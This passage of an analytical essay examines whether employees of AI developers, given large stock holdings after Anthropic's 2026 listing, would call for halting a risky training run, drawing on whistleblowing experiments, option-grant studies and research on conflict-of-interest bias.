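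The researchers varied three things. Some employees would receive a $5 reward for reporting, leaving them $2.50 better off. Some knew that members of the public could send a smiling, neutral or frowning face to anyone who reported. And in some sessions the public knew that law-breaking cost them money, while in others they knew only that it had happened. (The employees always knew about the harm.)

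| Share of employees willing to report | Public unaware of its losses | Public aware of its losses |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no faces | 19% | 23% |
| No reward, faces | 9% | 18% |
| Reward, no faces | 59% | 21% |
| Reward, faces | 40% | 57% |

With no reward and nobody to judge them, about one employee in five would pay to report the manager. That is a rough measure of how many would act on conscience alone, and it is not high for a cost of $2.50. Rewards generally raised the share a lot, but they made no difference when the public knew about its losses and could not send faces to judge the employee. Butler and colleagues had not expected this and could only speculate about the reason.

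The prospect of being judged seemed to discourage employees from reporting when the public was unaware of its losses. When the public was aware of them, that prospect raised reporting from 21% to 57% among employees who would get a reward, but did not raise it among those who would not. Making the harm visible did not increase reporting by itself.

Employees who feared disapproval were mostly wrong, since members of the public sent smiling faces in 63% of cases and frowning ones in 4%. Oddly, they sent fewer smiles when they knew they had lost money, perhaps because they were annoyed in general or saw the employee as part of the guilty firm.

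There were only about 26 employees in each of the eight groups, and the sums of money were small. Reporting also punished the manager without preventing the harm, whereas the point of a halt is to prevent it. The experiment deliberately excluded free-riding. The computer picked one employee in each firm at random and carried out that person's decision, so nobody could leave the reporting to their colleague. Employees in a real company could, so even fewer of them might act out of conscience alone.

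The researcher's situation is closest to the left-hand column, because the public cannot see the harm that a model in training might do. If he expects to be judged and nobody rewards him, he is in the group where 9% were willing to report. That figure is not a forecast for staff at AI companies, who chose their work and often care about its effects, but who also stand to lose far more than $2.50.

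### What can replace self-protection

Almost all of this evidence involves a sense of duty, which seems to work best when a rule spells out what the duty is. The nurse at Virginia Mason could point to a protocol that required two tests, but the Thiokol engineers had no such rule because NASA had never set a minimum launch temperature for the seals. When flu vaccination at Virginia Mason was voluntary, only about half the staff had the vaccine each year, although it protected them as well as their patients. After the hospital made it a condition of employment, 98% had it, and the rest wore masks following a legal fight with the nurses' union. The staff may have acted more from obedience than from conscience, but this protected patients just as well. Duty is probably the most dependable of the substitutes for an AI researcher too, provided that his company has written down which test results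 call for a halt.

Identifying with victims can be a powerful motive, but it usually requires a victim people can picture. After Mary McClinton's death, Virginia Mason replaced its thirteen goals for the following year with a single goal, safety. It later named an annual award after her and began inviting patients to tell their stories to the board. Two years of training had not achieved what her death did. The people an AI system might harm are strangers, and for now the worst harms are hypothetical, so researchers have no particular victim to picture. Knowing who the victims are is not enough either. The employees in the laboratory knew exactly who would lose money, and most of them still kept quiet when reporting was at their own expense.

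Concern for professional reputation can lead people to halt work or to stay silent. McDonald told NASA managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry if anything went wrong. He was thinking about his reputation as well as the crew, and that helped him refuse. But hospital staff stay silent because they are afraid of looking incompetent, and a researcher who halts a run over a false alarm could look foolish within days. If he lets the run continue and it causes harm a year later, perhaps nobody will trace the harm back to him. Concern for reputation is therefore more likely to discourage the researcher from halting work than it was to discourage McDonald, unless someone records who raised concerns and who dismissed them.

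The approval of colleagues is the least predictable of these motives. In the experiment, expecting to be judged could help or hinder, and the Swiss cancer staff were less willing to question a senior doctor's prescription in front of others. AI developers may be better than hospitals in this respect, because if Marks is right that senior staff are the most worried, the researcher could get more sympathy from his superiors than a junior nurse would. He may also underestimate that sympathy, as the employees in the laboratory apparently underestimated the public's. However, a manager can worry about AI in general and still oppose halting this particular run.

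All four motives could fail against a superior who was determined to go ahead. The nurse and the Thiokol engineers had much the same reasons to object, and both were right about the danger. The nurse could telephone someone with the power to overrule the doctor, and that person took her side. But the engineers had already made their case to the most senior people in the room.

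## How much stock AI employees hold and what a halt would cost them

Employees of an AI developer have to weigh duty and reputation against money, and for many of them the amounts are now very large. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. At that price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion and its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in stock, an average of $44 million each, as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. How much of that would a halt put at risk, and could a halt ever leave employees better off?

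### Who owns what at Anthropic

The average overstates what most employees own because early employees own far more than recent ones. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives modelled estimates from Hill.com in which nearly every employee has at least $1 million, up to 2,800 have more than $10 million, and 600 have more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half the staff, the median employee would have around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The top 600 would together own at least $60 billion. The model may be wrong in places, and Fore cites a count of at least 400 for the richest group. The seven co-founders have about $19.9 billion each.

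Most of this wealth comes from options with low exercise prices. According to the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, staff held around 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At a share price of $83, the average option would yield a gain of $80.09, making the options worth about $144 billion and the other awards at least $91 billion. Together, these come close to Fore's total. The count may include awards held by people who have left, and it may miss shares that staff already own outright, so the $44 million average could be too high or too low.

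Options with such a low exercise price behave almost like ordinary shares. In the earlier example, with a $10 exercise price and a $30 share price, a one-third fall in the share price halved the spread. At Anthropic, a 1% fall in the share price reduces the average option's spread by only about 1.04%, and the price would have to fall by more than 96% to make that option worthless. A recent hire whose options have a higher exercise price would lose a larger percentage of their spread from the same small fall.

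### When staff can sell

Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with $10 million in stock could sell up to $1 million on the first day, another $3.5 million probably in early 2027, and the remaining $5.5 million later. MarketWatch puts the first-day allowance for staff, former staff and other insiders at 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Nobody outside the company knows how many of these insiders sold.

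The share price could fall in the meantime for reasons unrelated to safety. Between mid-December and early February, lock-ups end on about 1.3 billion more shares held by investors and employees, and lock-ups on a further 1.7 billion end after the earnings report. MarketWatch's columnist expects that much selling to push the price down. Shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it listed, and employees who kept theirs lost money, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

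An employee who plans to call for a halt cannot protect himself by selling his stock first, even if his lock-up has ended, because US law forbids insiders from trading on important information that the public does not have.

OpenAI filed draft listing papers confidentially in June 2026 but has not yet listed, so its staff have relied on tender offers to sell shares. In October 2025 about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to the Chinese technology news site 36氪 (*还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元*, 2026). Around 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others sold about $8.3 million on average. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, which excluded recent hires.

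OpenAI completed another employee share sale in August 2026, worth roughly $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, as 李 reports in *IPO前再套现：OpenAI完成70亿美元员工股权交易*. Current and former employees could take part. By June, OpenAI had already held at least eight such sales in five years, from which its employees received more than $9 billion, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*. Anthropic started later, holding its first buyback in May 2025 and arranging another sale early in 2026.

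Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta also receive stock, but its price depends much less on any one model, because Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earn most of their money from advertising. If a halt lowered the value of a company's AI models by 5%, the share price would fall by nearly 5% at Anthropic, where the models make up nearly the whole company, but by only 0.5% at a company where they make up a tenth. Alphabet and Meta shares also trade on an exchange, so employees can normally sell them soon after they vest. A Google researcher with $10 million of stock therefore risks losing less from a halt than an Anthropic researcher with the same amount, although investors could still sell Alphabet shares if they thought Google was falling behind in AI.

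### What a halt would do to the share price

Anthropic has told investors to expect some delays. Its prospectus describes a team that checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, after which the company may delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use (Sharma, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledges that commercial goals and competitive pressure affect its safety decisions. Investors who read this before buying presumably allowed for an occasional halt in the price they paid. A halt should then move the price only if it lasts longer than they expected or reveals a problem with the model.

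Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The figures that Parekh (2026) collects in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent 48% of it, about $5.6 billion, on computing. If a 90-day halt wasted all of that computing, the loss would equal about 0.4% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. This overstates the cost of a training pause, because many of the computers would keep serving customers.

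A halt that wiped out a whole quarter's revenue would be much worse. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or 1.1% of the company's value. The company could survive losing that much, since it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it has also promised to spend about $800 billion on computing over the coming years, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its customers can leave at any time. In a long halt, Anthropic could lose customers while still having to pay for the computing.

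The bigger danger for shareholders is probably losing ground to rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company's main plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if the plan fails. Anthropic's value on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by about 4% on news that revenue had grown by "only" 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thought the drop would have been larger if people had not already known that Anthropic's models had been weak for a time compared with its rivals' models. If one quarter of slower growth can lower the company's value by 4%, a halt that let a competitor pull ahead could easily cost more than 1%.

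There is no clear sign that the training pauses of 2026 changed the valuation of OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI had no listed shares, and Anthropic had none until late November, so there was no daily share price for nearly all of the year. OpenAI's August sale, at a valuation of $852 billion, doesn't show whether the pauses had an effect, because the company had planned it in March, when it completed a large funding round at the same valuation.

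The US government imposed a harsher interruption on Anthropic on 12 June, when it ordered the company to suspend its two most powerful models, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) describes a two-week halt. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for developers to slow the improvement of AI. The company's valuation still rose, from $900 billion earlier in the year to $1.5 trillion at the price investors paid in November. Revenue was growing very fast over the same months, so the valuation might have risen further without the suspension or Amodei's essay. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the whole industry does, which may have reassured shareholders.

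Ordinary trading has moved Anthropic's share price much more than any plausible two-week halt would. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell 9% to $88.30 on their second, a Friday. An employee whose stock was worth $10 million at the offer price lost more than $1 million on paper that day.

### One employee's gains and losses

Suppose the researcher has $10 million of exposure, like the median Anthropic employee, and halting the training run would lower the share price by 1%. He would lose $100,000, but the loss becomes real only if the price is still lower when he sells. These numbers are illustrative and ignore tax.

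The halt might also make him slightly safer. Economists put a money value on small risks of death by looking at what people will pay to avoid them. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies use figures of about that size. So if the halt lowers the researcher's own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, that reduction is worth $130 to him, while the halt costs him more than 700 times as much.

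The rigger is in nearly the opposite position. If stopping the lift removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed, stopping is worth $13,000 to her and costs her at most an hour's pay, perhaps $40.

These two workers differ in both danger and money, so it helps to swap one at a time.

| | Stopping costs an hour's pay ($40) | Stopping costs $100,000 of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids a 1 in 1,000 risk of death | Gains $12,960 | Loses $87,000 |
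| Avoids a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | Gains $90 | Loses $99,870 |

On these numbers, the stock matters more than the lack of danger. Without the stock, the researcher would have a very small selfish reason to halt. If he held the stock and also faced the rigger's level of danger, he would still lose money by stopping. But a worker in greater danger would stop even if she held the same stock. If the sling is visibly slipping and she has a 1 in 10 chance of being killed, getting out of the way is worth $1.3 million to her. The value of avoiding the danger equals the loss on the stock when the risk of death is about 1 in 130.

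Very few halts at an AI developer could make that much difference to the researcher's own safety. If he accepts Hubinger's estimate that the danger over the coming decade is more than 10%, a single halt would have to remove about a thirteenth of it. A rich researcher may value his own life at more than $13 million, but even at ten times that value, a 1 in 100,000 reduction in his risk of death is worth only $1,300 to him.

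Concern for strangers can still outweigh the stock. If the halt lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, it saves 80,000 lives on average, so the researcher needs to value each life at only $1.25 for the halt to be worth $100,000 to him. Most people would say they value a stranger's life at more than that, but $100,000 is easier to picture than a small change in the chance of extinction.

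Comparing losses in dollars also exaggerates how differently staff would feel them. If the stock fell 1%, someone holding $100 million of it would lose $1 million, and someone holding $1 million would lose $10,000. The first person's way of life would hardly change, but the second might have been counting on the money for a house deposit.

A 1% fall would cost Anthropic's staff about $2.3 billion on paper, or $440,000 for the average employee, so the researcher has good reason to expect his colleagues to argue with his decision. By contrast, a rigger who stops a lift may delay her crew for an hour, and in some workplaces they all keep their pay.

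### When shareholders gain from a halt

Stock can also give employees a reason to want a halt, because an accident could destroy the company. Call the fraction of the company's value that a halt costs *c*, and the amount by which the halt lowers the chance of a company-destroying accident *q*. If the company is worth *V*, shareholders pay *cV* for the halt and save *qV* on average. They gain only if *q* is greater than *c*. (Strictly, the halt's cost matters only if the company survives, so when an accident is quite likely the threshold is somewhat lower than *c*.)

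If employees care only about money, the point at which they should favour a halt doesn't depend on the company's value or the size of their holding. A receptionist with $50,000 of stock and a founder with $20 billion should therefore favour a halt at the same point, if they agree about the risks.

In a hypothetical case, an AI company is worth $1.5 trillion and a halt would cost it 1% of that, or $15 billion. The halt would lower the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. The accident would wipe out the company's value and do $20 trillion of harm to people outside it. On average, the halt would save shareholders $3 billion, leaving them $12 billion worse off after its cost. It would save everyone else $40 billion, so society as a whole would gain $28 billion. A researcher with $10 million of the company's stock would lose $80,000 on average.

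| Reduction in the chance of an accident (*q*) | Shareholders | Everyone else | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | –$14.25 billion | +$10 billion | –$4.25 billion |
| 0.2% | –$12 billion | +$40 billion | +$28 billion |
| 1% | $0 | +$200 billion | +$200 billion |
| 2% | +$15 billion | +$400 billion | +$415 billion |

Society gains from this halt if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than about 0.07%, but shareholders gain only if it lowers it by more than 1%. Between those two figures, an employee who followed his financial interest would let the run continue when it ought to stop. Above 1%, his stock would give him a reason to halt it, which could matter a good deal when the danger is obvious to people inside the company.

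Cheaper halts bring the two interests closer together. A two-week pause that wasted all of Anthropic's computing, at its second-quarter rate of spending, would cost about 0.06% of the company's value. Shareholders would gain if the pause lowered the chance of ruin by more than about 1 in 1,750. This assumes that no rival gets ahead during the pause and that investors do not panic.

Most accidents would hurt the company without destroying it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a harmful event could lead to lawsuits and regulatory action, damage its reputation and drive customers away. If an accident would lower the share price by 30%, a halt that lowers it by 1% benefits shareholders financially only if it reduces the probability of the accident by more than 3.3 percentage points. Stock therefore gives employees the most reason to prevent accidents that would be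 traced to their company and frighten its customers. They have little financial reason to prevent harm that nobody could trace to the company, or that spreads slowly among people who never bought anything from it.

Employees also have to estimate *q* themselves, and they may well disagree about it. The cost of a halt is easier to estimate, because investors price the company every day and there is no comparable daily estimate of the chance of an accident.

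### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

The gap between shareholders and everyone else is so wide partly because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they put into a company but do not have to pay its remaining debts. In the example, the victims could sue for $20 trillion but collect only what the company and its insurers could pay. An accident that does $20 trillion of harm costs a shareholder no more than one that does $2 trillion, because either would make his stock worthless.

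The researcher's $10 million in stock is 1/150,000 of the company. The same fraction of the harm would be about $133 million, but the most he can lose on his stock is $10 million. If shareholders had to pay for all the harm, reducing the chance of the accident by 0.2 percentage points would save them $43 billion on average, so they would be willing to spend $15 billion on the halt. Shareholders could never pay for all the harm, however, so abolishing limited liability would not completely close the gap between the harm and their losses.

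Insurers might normally cover part of the harm, which would give them their own reasons to want a halt. But Anthropic tells investors that a catastrophic AI accident could be too big for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else. This is not very surprising, since a prospectus exists to inform people who might buy the shares, but an employee who thinks about risk mainly in terms of his stock would also overlook the risks to other people.

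As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors could therefore approve the halt in the example even though shareholders would lose $12 billion, but the researcher would still lose $80,000 on average.

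### Unvested stock and money already in the bank

If a halt lowers the share price, the researcher loses the same $100,000 whether he or a colleague called it. His stock therefore gives him a reason to talk a colleague out of halting the run, as well as to keep quiet himself.

The risk of forfeiting unvested stock falls only on the person who calls the halt. Suppose $4 million of an employee's $10 million in stock has yet to vest, and he thinks there is a 5% chance that calling a halt will get him dismissed. His expected loss is $200,000, twice what he would lose from the fall in the share price. Even if the halt would raise the value of the company, he would prefer a colleague to call it. If he is dismissed, he keeps his vested stock, although a lock-up may stop him from selling it for some time.

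Someone who has already sold shares can risk dismissal more easily. Imagine two researchers who each hold $10 million of stock, of which $4 million is unvested. One has $50,000 in savings. The other sold $8.3 million of shares in an earlier tender offer and has perhaps $5 million left after tax. Both would lose the same $4 million of unvested stock if dismissed. But the first might worry about paying the mortgage while his vested stock was locked up, while the second could live comfortably for decades without another job.

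36氪 notes that founders have traditionally tried to stop staff from selling a lot of stock before a listing, because people who are already rich may not want to work so hard. OpenAI allowed such sales anyway, partly to stop rivals such as Meta from luring its staff away. Wilson likewise presents the sales as a way to keep employees, who get frustrated when they are wealthy on paper but can't spend the money. The sales could also make staff less afraid of being fired.

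Selling some stock does not always reduce exposure by much. Suppose an OpenAI employee held $60 million of shares in October 2025, when the company was valued at $500 billion, and sold the maximum allowed, $30 million. By March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before new investment, so the remaining shares would have grown to about $44 million. The employee could lose all of that and still be rich, but a 1% fall in the share price would cost $440,000, nearly three-quarters of the $600,000 it would have cost before the sale.

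The employees who can afford to object are also mostly those who joined early. OpenAI's two-year rule excluded recent hires from the October sale, and they are likely to have the most unvested stock relative to their savings. A recent hire who tests the next model may be the person best placed to spot a problem but least able to afford the financial risk of raising it.

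## Evidence on whether stock pay keeps employees quiet

A researcher who would lose money from a halt may see the danger in a training run but keep quiet to protect his stock (deterrence). His stock may also lead him to judge the danger smaller than he otherwise would, so that he honestly thinks the run can continue (biased belief). His colleagues would see the same silence in both cases and might never learn the reason for it.

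### Option grants at companies that misreported

Most research on whether stock pay deters employees from speaking up concerns accounting fraud. A company that misreports its finances usually makes itself look more successful than it is, which raises its share price. The price often falls sharply when someone exposes the misreporting, so employees with stock options have a financial reason not to expose it.

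Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for signs that companies use stock options to keep employees quiet. They examined 784 shareholder legal actions against 663 companies over alleged misreporting. During the alleged misreporting, these companies gave their rank and file (everyone below the senior executives) options over an average of 2.49% of the company's shares, compared with 1.62% at a control group of companies. They also gave more options in those years than in other years. Fortune (2017) reports that grants were 14% higher during the alleged misreporting and fell by 32% after it ended.

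Companies that granted more options also had fewer whistleblowers. During the misreporting, companies where no employee made an allegation granted options on 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at companies where an employee did. Columbia Business School (2016), where one of the researchers worked, presented the results as an explanation for why there are so few whistleblowers.

Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the study, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Company records show how many options staff received, but not why managers granted them or what the staff knew. Options and misreporting might also go together for reasons other than managers trying to buy silence. A company that is short of cash has a motive to make its accounts look better, and it may pay staff in options because it cannot afford higher salaries. Or a company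 may inflate its share price for some other purpose and then find that options have become a cheap way to pay people.

The amounts also look too small to keep employees quiet. At a hypothetical company worth $1 billion with 2,000 rank-and-file employees, the gap between 2.49% and 1.62% comes to options on $8.7 million of shares, or $4,350 of shares per employee. A new option's exercise price equals the current share price, so an employee who exposed the fraud would mostly lose the chance of a future gain on those shares. That seems unlikely to silence many people who knew about a crime, though managers could have given more of the options to the few who did know, and an average would not show it. If amounts this small do keep people quiet, the far larger holdings at AI developers should be a strong deterrent. Otherwise, something else explains the pattern, and it is a poor guide to how AI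 staff would behave.

Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested Sloan's alternative explanations on a broader kind of behaviour, earnings management, which means arranging a company's accounts or transactions to give a misleading picture of its performance. In their sample of 9,508 firm-years (one company observed for one year) between 2004 and 2016, when companies gave ordinary staff more options, they also did more earnings management. Neither a shortage of cash nor an inflated share price explained the link.

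The extra earnings management came from the way the companies did business. Some sold to customers on unusually easy credit, which raises sales now but increases the risk that customers never pay. Others made more goods than they needed, which spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units and makes each one look cheaper to produce. Staff with more options did not seem to change accounting judgements. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that ordinary employees have more chance than executives to influence day-to-day operations because they are closer to the work. The link between staff options and earnings management was stronger in companies with fewer employees and weaker in those with more independent boards.

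Earnings management is in some ways a better comparison for AI than fraud is, because offering a customer easy credit is usually legal, and so is deciding that a borderline test result does not justify a delay. But Holderness and colleagues could not tell whether the employees or their executives were responsible for the earnings management. Managers who hand out more options may also set more aggressive targets, and those targets could have caused it. They add that options may make people work harder, which could be worth more to a company than the earnings management costs it.

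### What managers say they would do

Experiments can isolate the effect of stock by changing only the stock a person holds. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared managers who had restricted stock with managers who had unrestricted stock. Restricted stock made managers more likely to blow the whistle when large rewards for reporting were available, but could discourage them when they were not.

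This is probably because someone who is free to sell can do so before the bad news comes out. A manager with restricted stock has to keep it while the price falls, so he may want to stop the fraud early, before it does more damage to the company, or he may want it never to come out. A large reward could persuade him to report it. An Anthropic employee whose shares are under lock-up is in much the same position, except that he could not normally expect a reward for calling a halt. His shares therefore probably discourage him from calling one.

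*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft that Scheetz, Wall and Wilson were still revising substantially, examines what happens when the timing and value of options vary together. They recruited 211 people who had received stock options, mostly managers and executives. Each read about a department manager who receives about 80% of his yearly pay in options and discovers that his superior keeps recording expenses as assets, which overstates the company's earnings.

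The first quarter of the options would vest the next day for some participants and in four years for others. The share price was $30 for everyone, but the exercise price was either $20, which made the options valuable, or $40, which made them worthless for the time being. Participants then rated how likely they would be to report the superior through an anonymous website, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

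| Average likelihood of reporting | Exercise price $20 | Exercise price $40 |
|---|---|---|
| First options vest tomorrow | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| First options vest in four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

Managers with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report fraud, although they had the most to lose. This is the opposite of what we would expect if stock simply deterred reporting. Scheetz and colleagues explain the result with construal level theory, which holds that people think concretely about things that are close to them and more abstractly about distant things. On this account, a manager whose valuable options are about to vest sees clearly what the fraud could do to the company and wants to stop it before the damage grows. A manager whose options are worthless and years from vesting can think about right and wrong without money interfering. The choice is less clear for managers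 in the other two groups.

A less flattering explanation is that some people planned to sell their stock before reporting the fraud, so they had little to fear from a fall in the share price. Of the 93 people with options about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock if they discovered the fraud. About half of these said they would sell before reporting, which would be roughly a third of the whole group. Selling on that knowledge is insider trading, and 85% of those asked said they realised this. However, people who planned to sell were no more likely than the others to say they would report, so selling first cannot explain the whole result.

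The answers about selling are also odd because they were much the same whether or not the options were valuable, even though exercising an option to buy at $40 in order to sell at $30 would lose money. Participants may have been thinking about other shares, or they may not have followed the financial details closely. More than a fifth of them at first gave a wrong answer about how much of the manager's pay the options made up, and had to reread the scenario.

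The differences between the groups are also small. All four averages are above 5, so most people in every group said they would probably report. Scheetz and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for a difference in the predicted direction and so are more likely to detect it. Under ordinary two-sided tests, the gaps between the highest group and the two lowest could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger when the researchers control for people's experience, self-interest and desire to look good.

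Another 216 salaried employees answered a version of the scenario that did not include options. They averaged 5.85, compared with 5.69 across the options groups, a difference that could also be due to chance. The draft presents this as support for Sloan's view that options alone do not silence people, but the support is weaker than it looks because 57% of the comparison group had held stock options at some point.

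*Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), a later study by the same team, found that people in public companies were more likely to report when vesting took longer, while people in private companies were more likely to report when it was shorter. If both results held, a long vesting schedule would have discouraged Anthropic's staff from speaking up until the company listed its shares in November, and encouraged them since. Such a sudden reversal is possible, but it seems a good reason not to rely on either result.

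The experiment also overstates how willing people are to report real fraud, because it asked what they would do about an imaginary one. Reporting meant filling in an anonymous form, and nobody lost a job or a friend over it.

### How people on one side come to believe it

Deterrence requires an employee to notice a problem and decide to say nothing. Auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books, often seem to miss the problem. Their reports are useful only if the auditors are independent, but the company they audit hires and pays them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most auditors who go easy on a client are not corrupt. Small pressures build up over the years and slant their conclusions without their realising it, a process the paper calls moral seduction. The auditors feel their decisions are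 justified and think outsiders exaggerate the problem of conflicts of interest.

A similar pattern has been reported among stock analysts, whose banks often wanted business from the companies they rated. In 2000, when the main US stock indexes all fell, 99% of brokerage analysts' recommendations to clients were "strong buy", "buy" or "hold". These public recommendations don't show what the analysts privately believed, so some may have known their ratings were too favorable.

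*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes three experiments. The first involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four biggest US accounting firms. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half imagined working for an outside investor who was considering investing in it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21% of the time.

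An eight-point gap is not huge, but it appeared even though the auditors had only imagined the client and had good reason to be careful. The consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. When they valued the disputed items themselves, those who imagined working for the company again leaned in its favour, but that difference could have been chance.

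The second experiment separated what people say from what they believe. In it, 112 members of the public bargained over a fictional company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All the agents read the same information about the company. After advising their clients, they gave the experimenter a valuation that the clients would never see. Agents earned an extra $3 if their figure was within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of professors, so they had good reason to be honest. Even so, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

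The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third experiment, which repeated the exercise with some changes, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25% were right.

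These experiments are less helpful on whether money causes the bias. In the second one, some agents received a flat fee of $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some might get further business from the client. The agents' private valuations favoured the client in all three groups, and the form of pay made no clear difference. In the third experiment every agent received the flat fee, and sellers' agents still valued the company about $5 million higher than buyers' agents did, so taking someone's side was enough to produce the bias.

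If AI employees are similar, a researcher who sold all his shares would still tend to see his company's models as the company does, because he works there. Selling the stock would remove a reason for silence but leave much of the bias. Moore and colleagues suggest that money may even be the easier influence to resist. A person who argues for one side because he is paid to can tell himself that and keep his own opinion, but someone who does it out of loyalty can't explain it that way and may change his mind to match what he said.

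The amounts at stake were tiny, though. An agent whose pay depended on results earned 50 cents for every $1 million on the price. The study also had only 56 agents, divided among the different arrangements. A researcher with $10 million in stock might well react more strongly. He also works for the company and owns part of it, so his loyalty and his financial interest both favor the company.

### The bankers who bought houses

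Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and sold investors the right to the repayments, a practice called securitisation. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, many of these securities lost most of their value. A common explanation is that the people who dealt in them knew the housing market was about to crash but carried on for the bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by examining what those people did with their own homes.

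"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the property dealings of 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation, most of them from the attendance list of an industry conference in January 2006. It compared them with 400 analysts who followed large companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. A manager who expected a crash could have sold a house while prices were high, or at least not bought another. He bought his home with his own money, so a bonus for selling bad securities gave him no reason to fool himself about its value.

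The securitisation managers did not sell early. From 2004 to 2006, when prices were rising fastest, they sold homes at about the same rate as the analysts and lawyers. They also bought more. In 2005, they made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home per 100 existing homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. After adjusting for age and the number of homes already owned, the difference from the analysts is statistically significant, but the difference from the lawyers is not. The difference from the analysts was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York.

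On average, all three groups would have done better over the decade if they had kept the homes they had in 2000 and never bought or sold. By trading, the securitisation managers lost about 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts did. Within securitisation, people whose firms created and sold the securities did worse with their own houses than people whose firms bought them. One would expect the opposite if the sellers had known that house prices were going to fall.

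Higher pay probably explains some of the buying. The average income of securitisation managers who bought homes rose by $92,000 between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with $58,000 for the analysts. But the managers did not buy more cautiously relative to their incomes, as we would expect if they had foreseen a crash that would also end their bonuses. Between 2007 and 2009, many sold the homes they had bought during the boom.

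So most of these managers seem to have believed in the market they were helping to inflate, but the study cannot show that their pay made them believe in it. People who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into mortgage securities, and even a careful, impartial person might have missed the bubble. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housing shares. The managers also weren't poor borrowers with risky loans, so their own houses are weak evidence of what they thought of those loans.

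AI developers have a similar selection problem, since people who think the work is too dangerous to do at all presumably don't apply. But a large stake has clearly not convinced everyone at these companies that AI is safe. Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the risk of extinction while working at Anthropic. Such statements would be hard to explain if stock biased AI employees as thoroughly as housing seems to have affected the bankers, but there could still be a smaller bias. An employee might accept that AI in general is very dangerous and still be too quick to decide that the model he is working on this month is fine. A halt depends on that narrower judgement, as do his company's schedule and share price.

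### Why biased belief is harder to correct

To see why the difference matters, suppose 100 researchers on different teams each see the same worrying test result. Suppose also that if none of them owned stock, 60 would judge the run dangerous and 30 of those would speak up.

| | Judge the run dangerous | Speak up |
|---|---|---|
| No stock | 60 | 30 |
| Stock deters them | 60 | 15 |
| Stock biases their beliefs | 30 | 15 |

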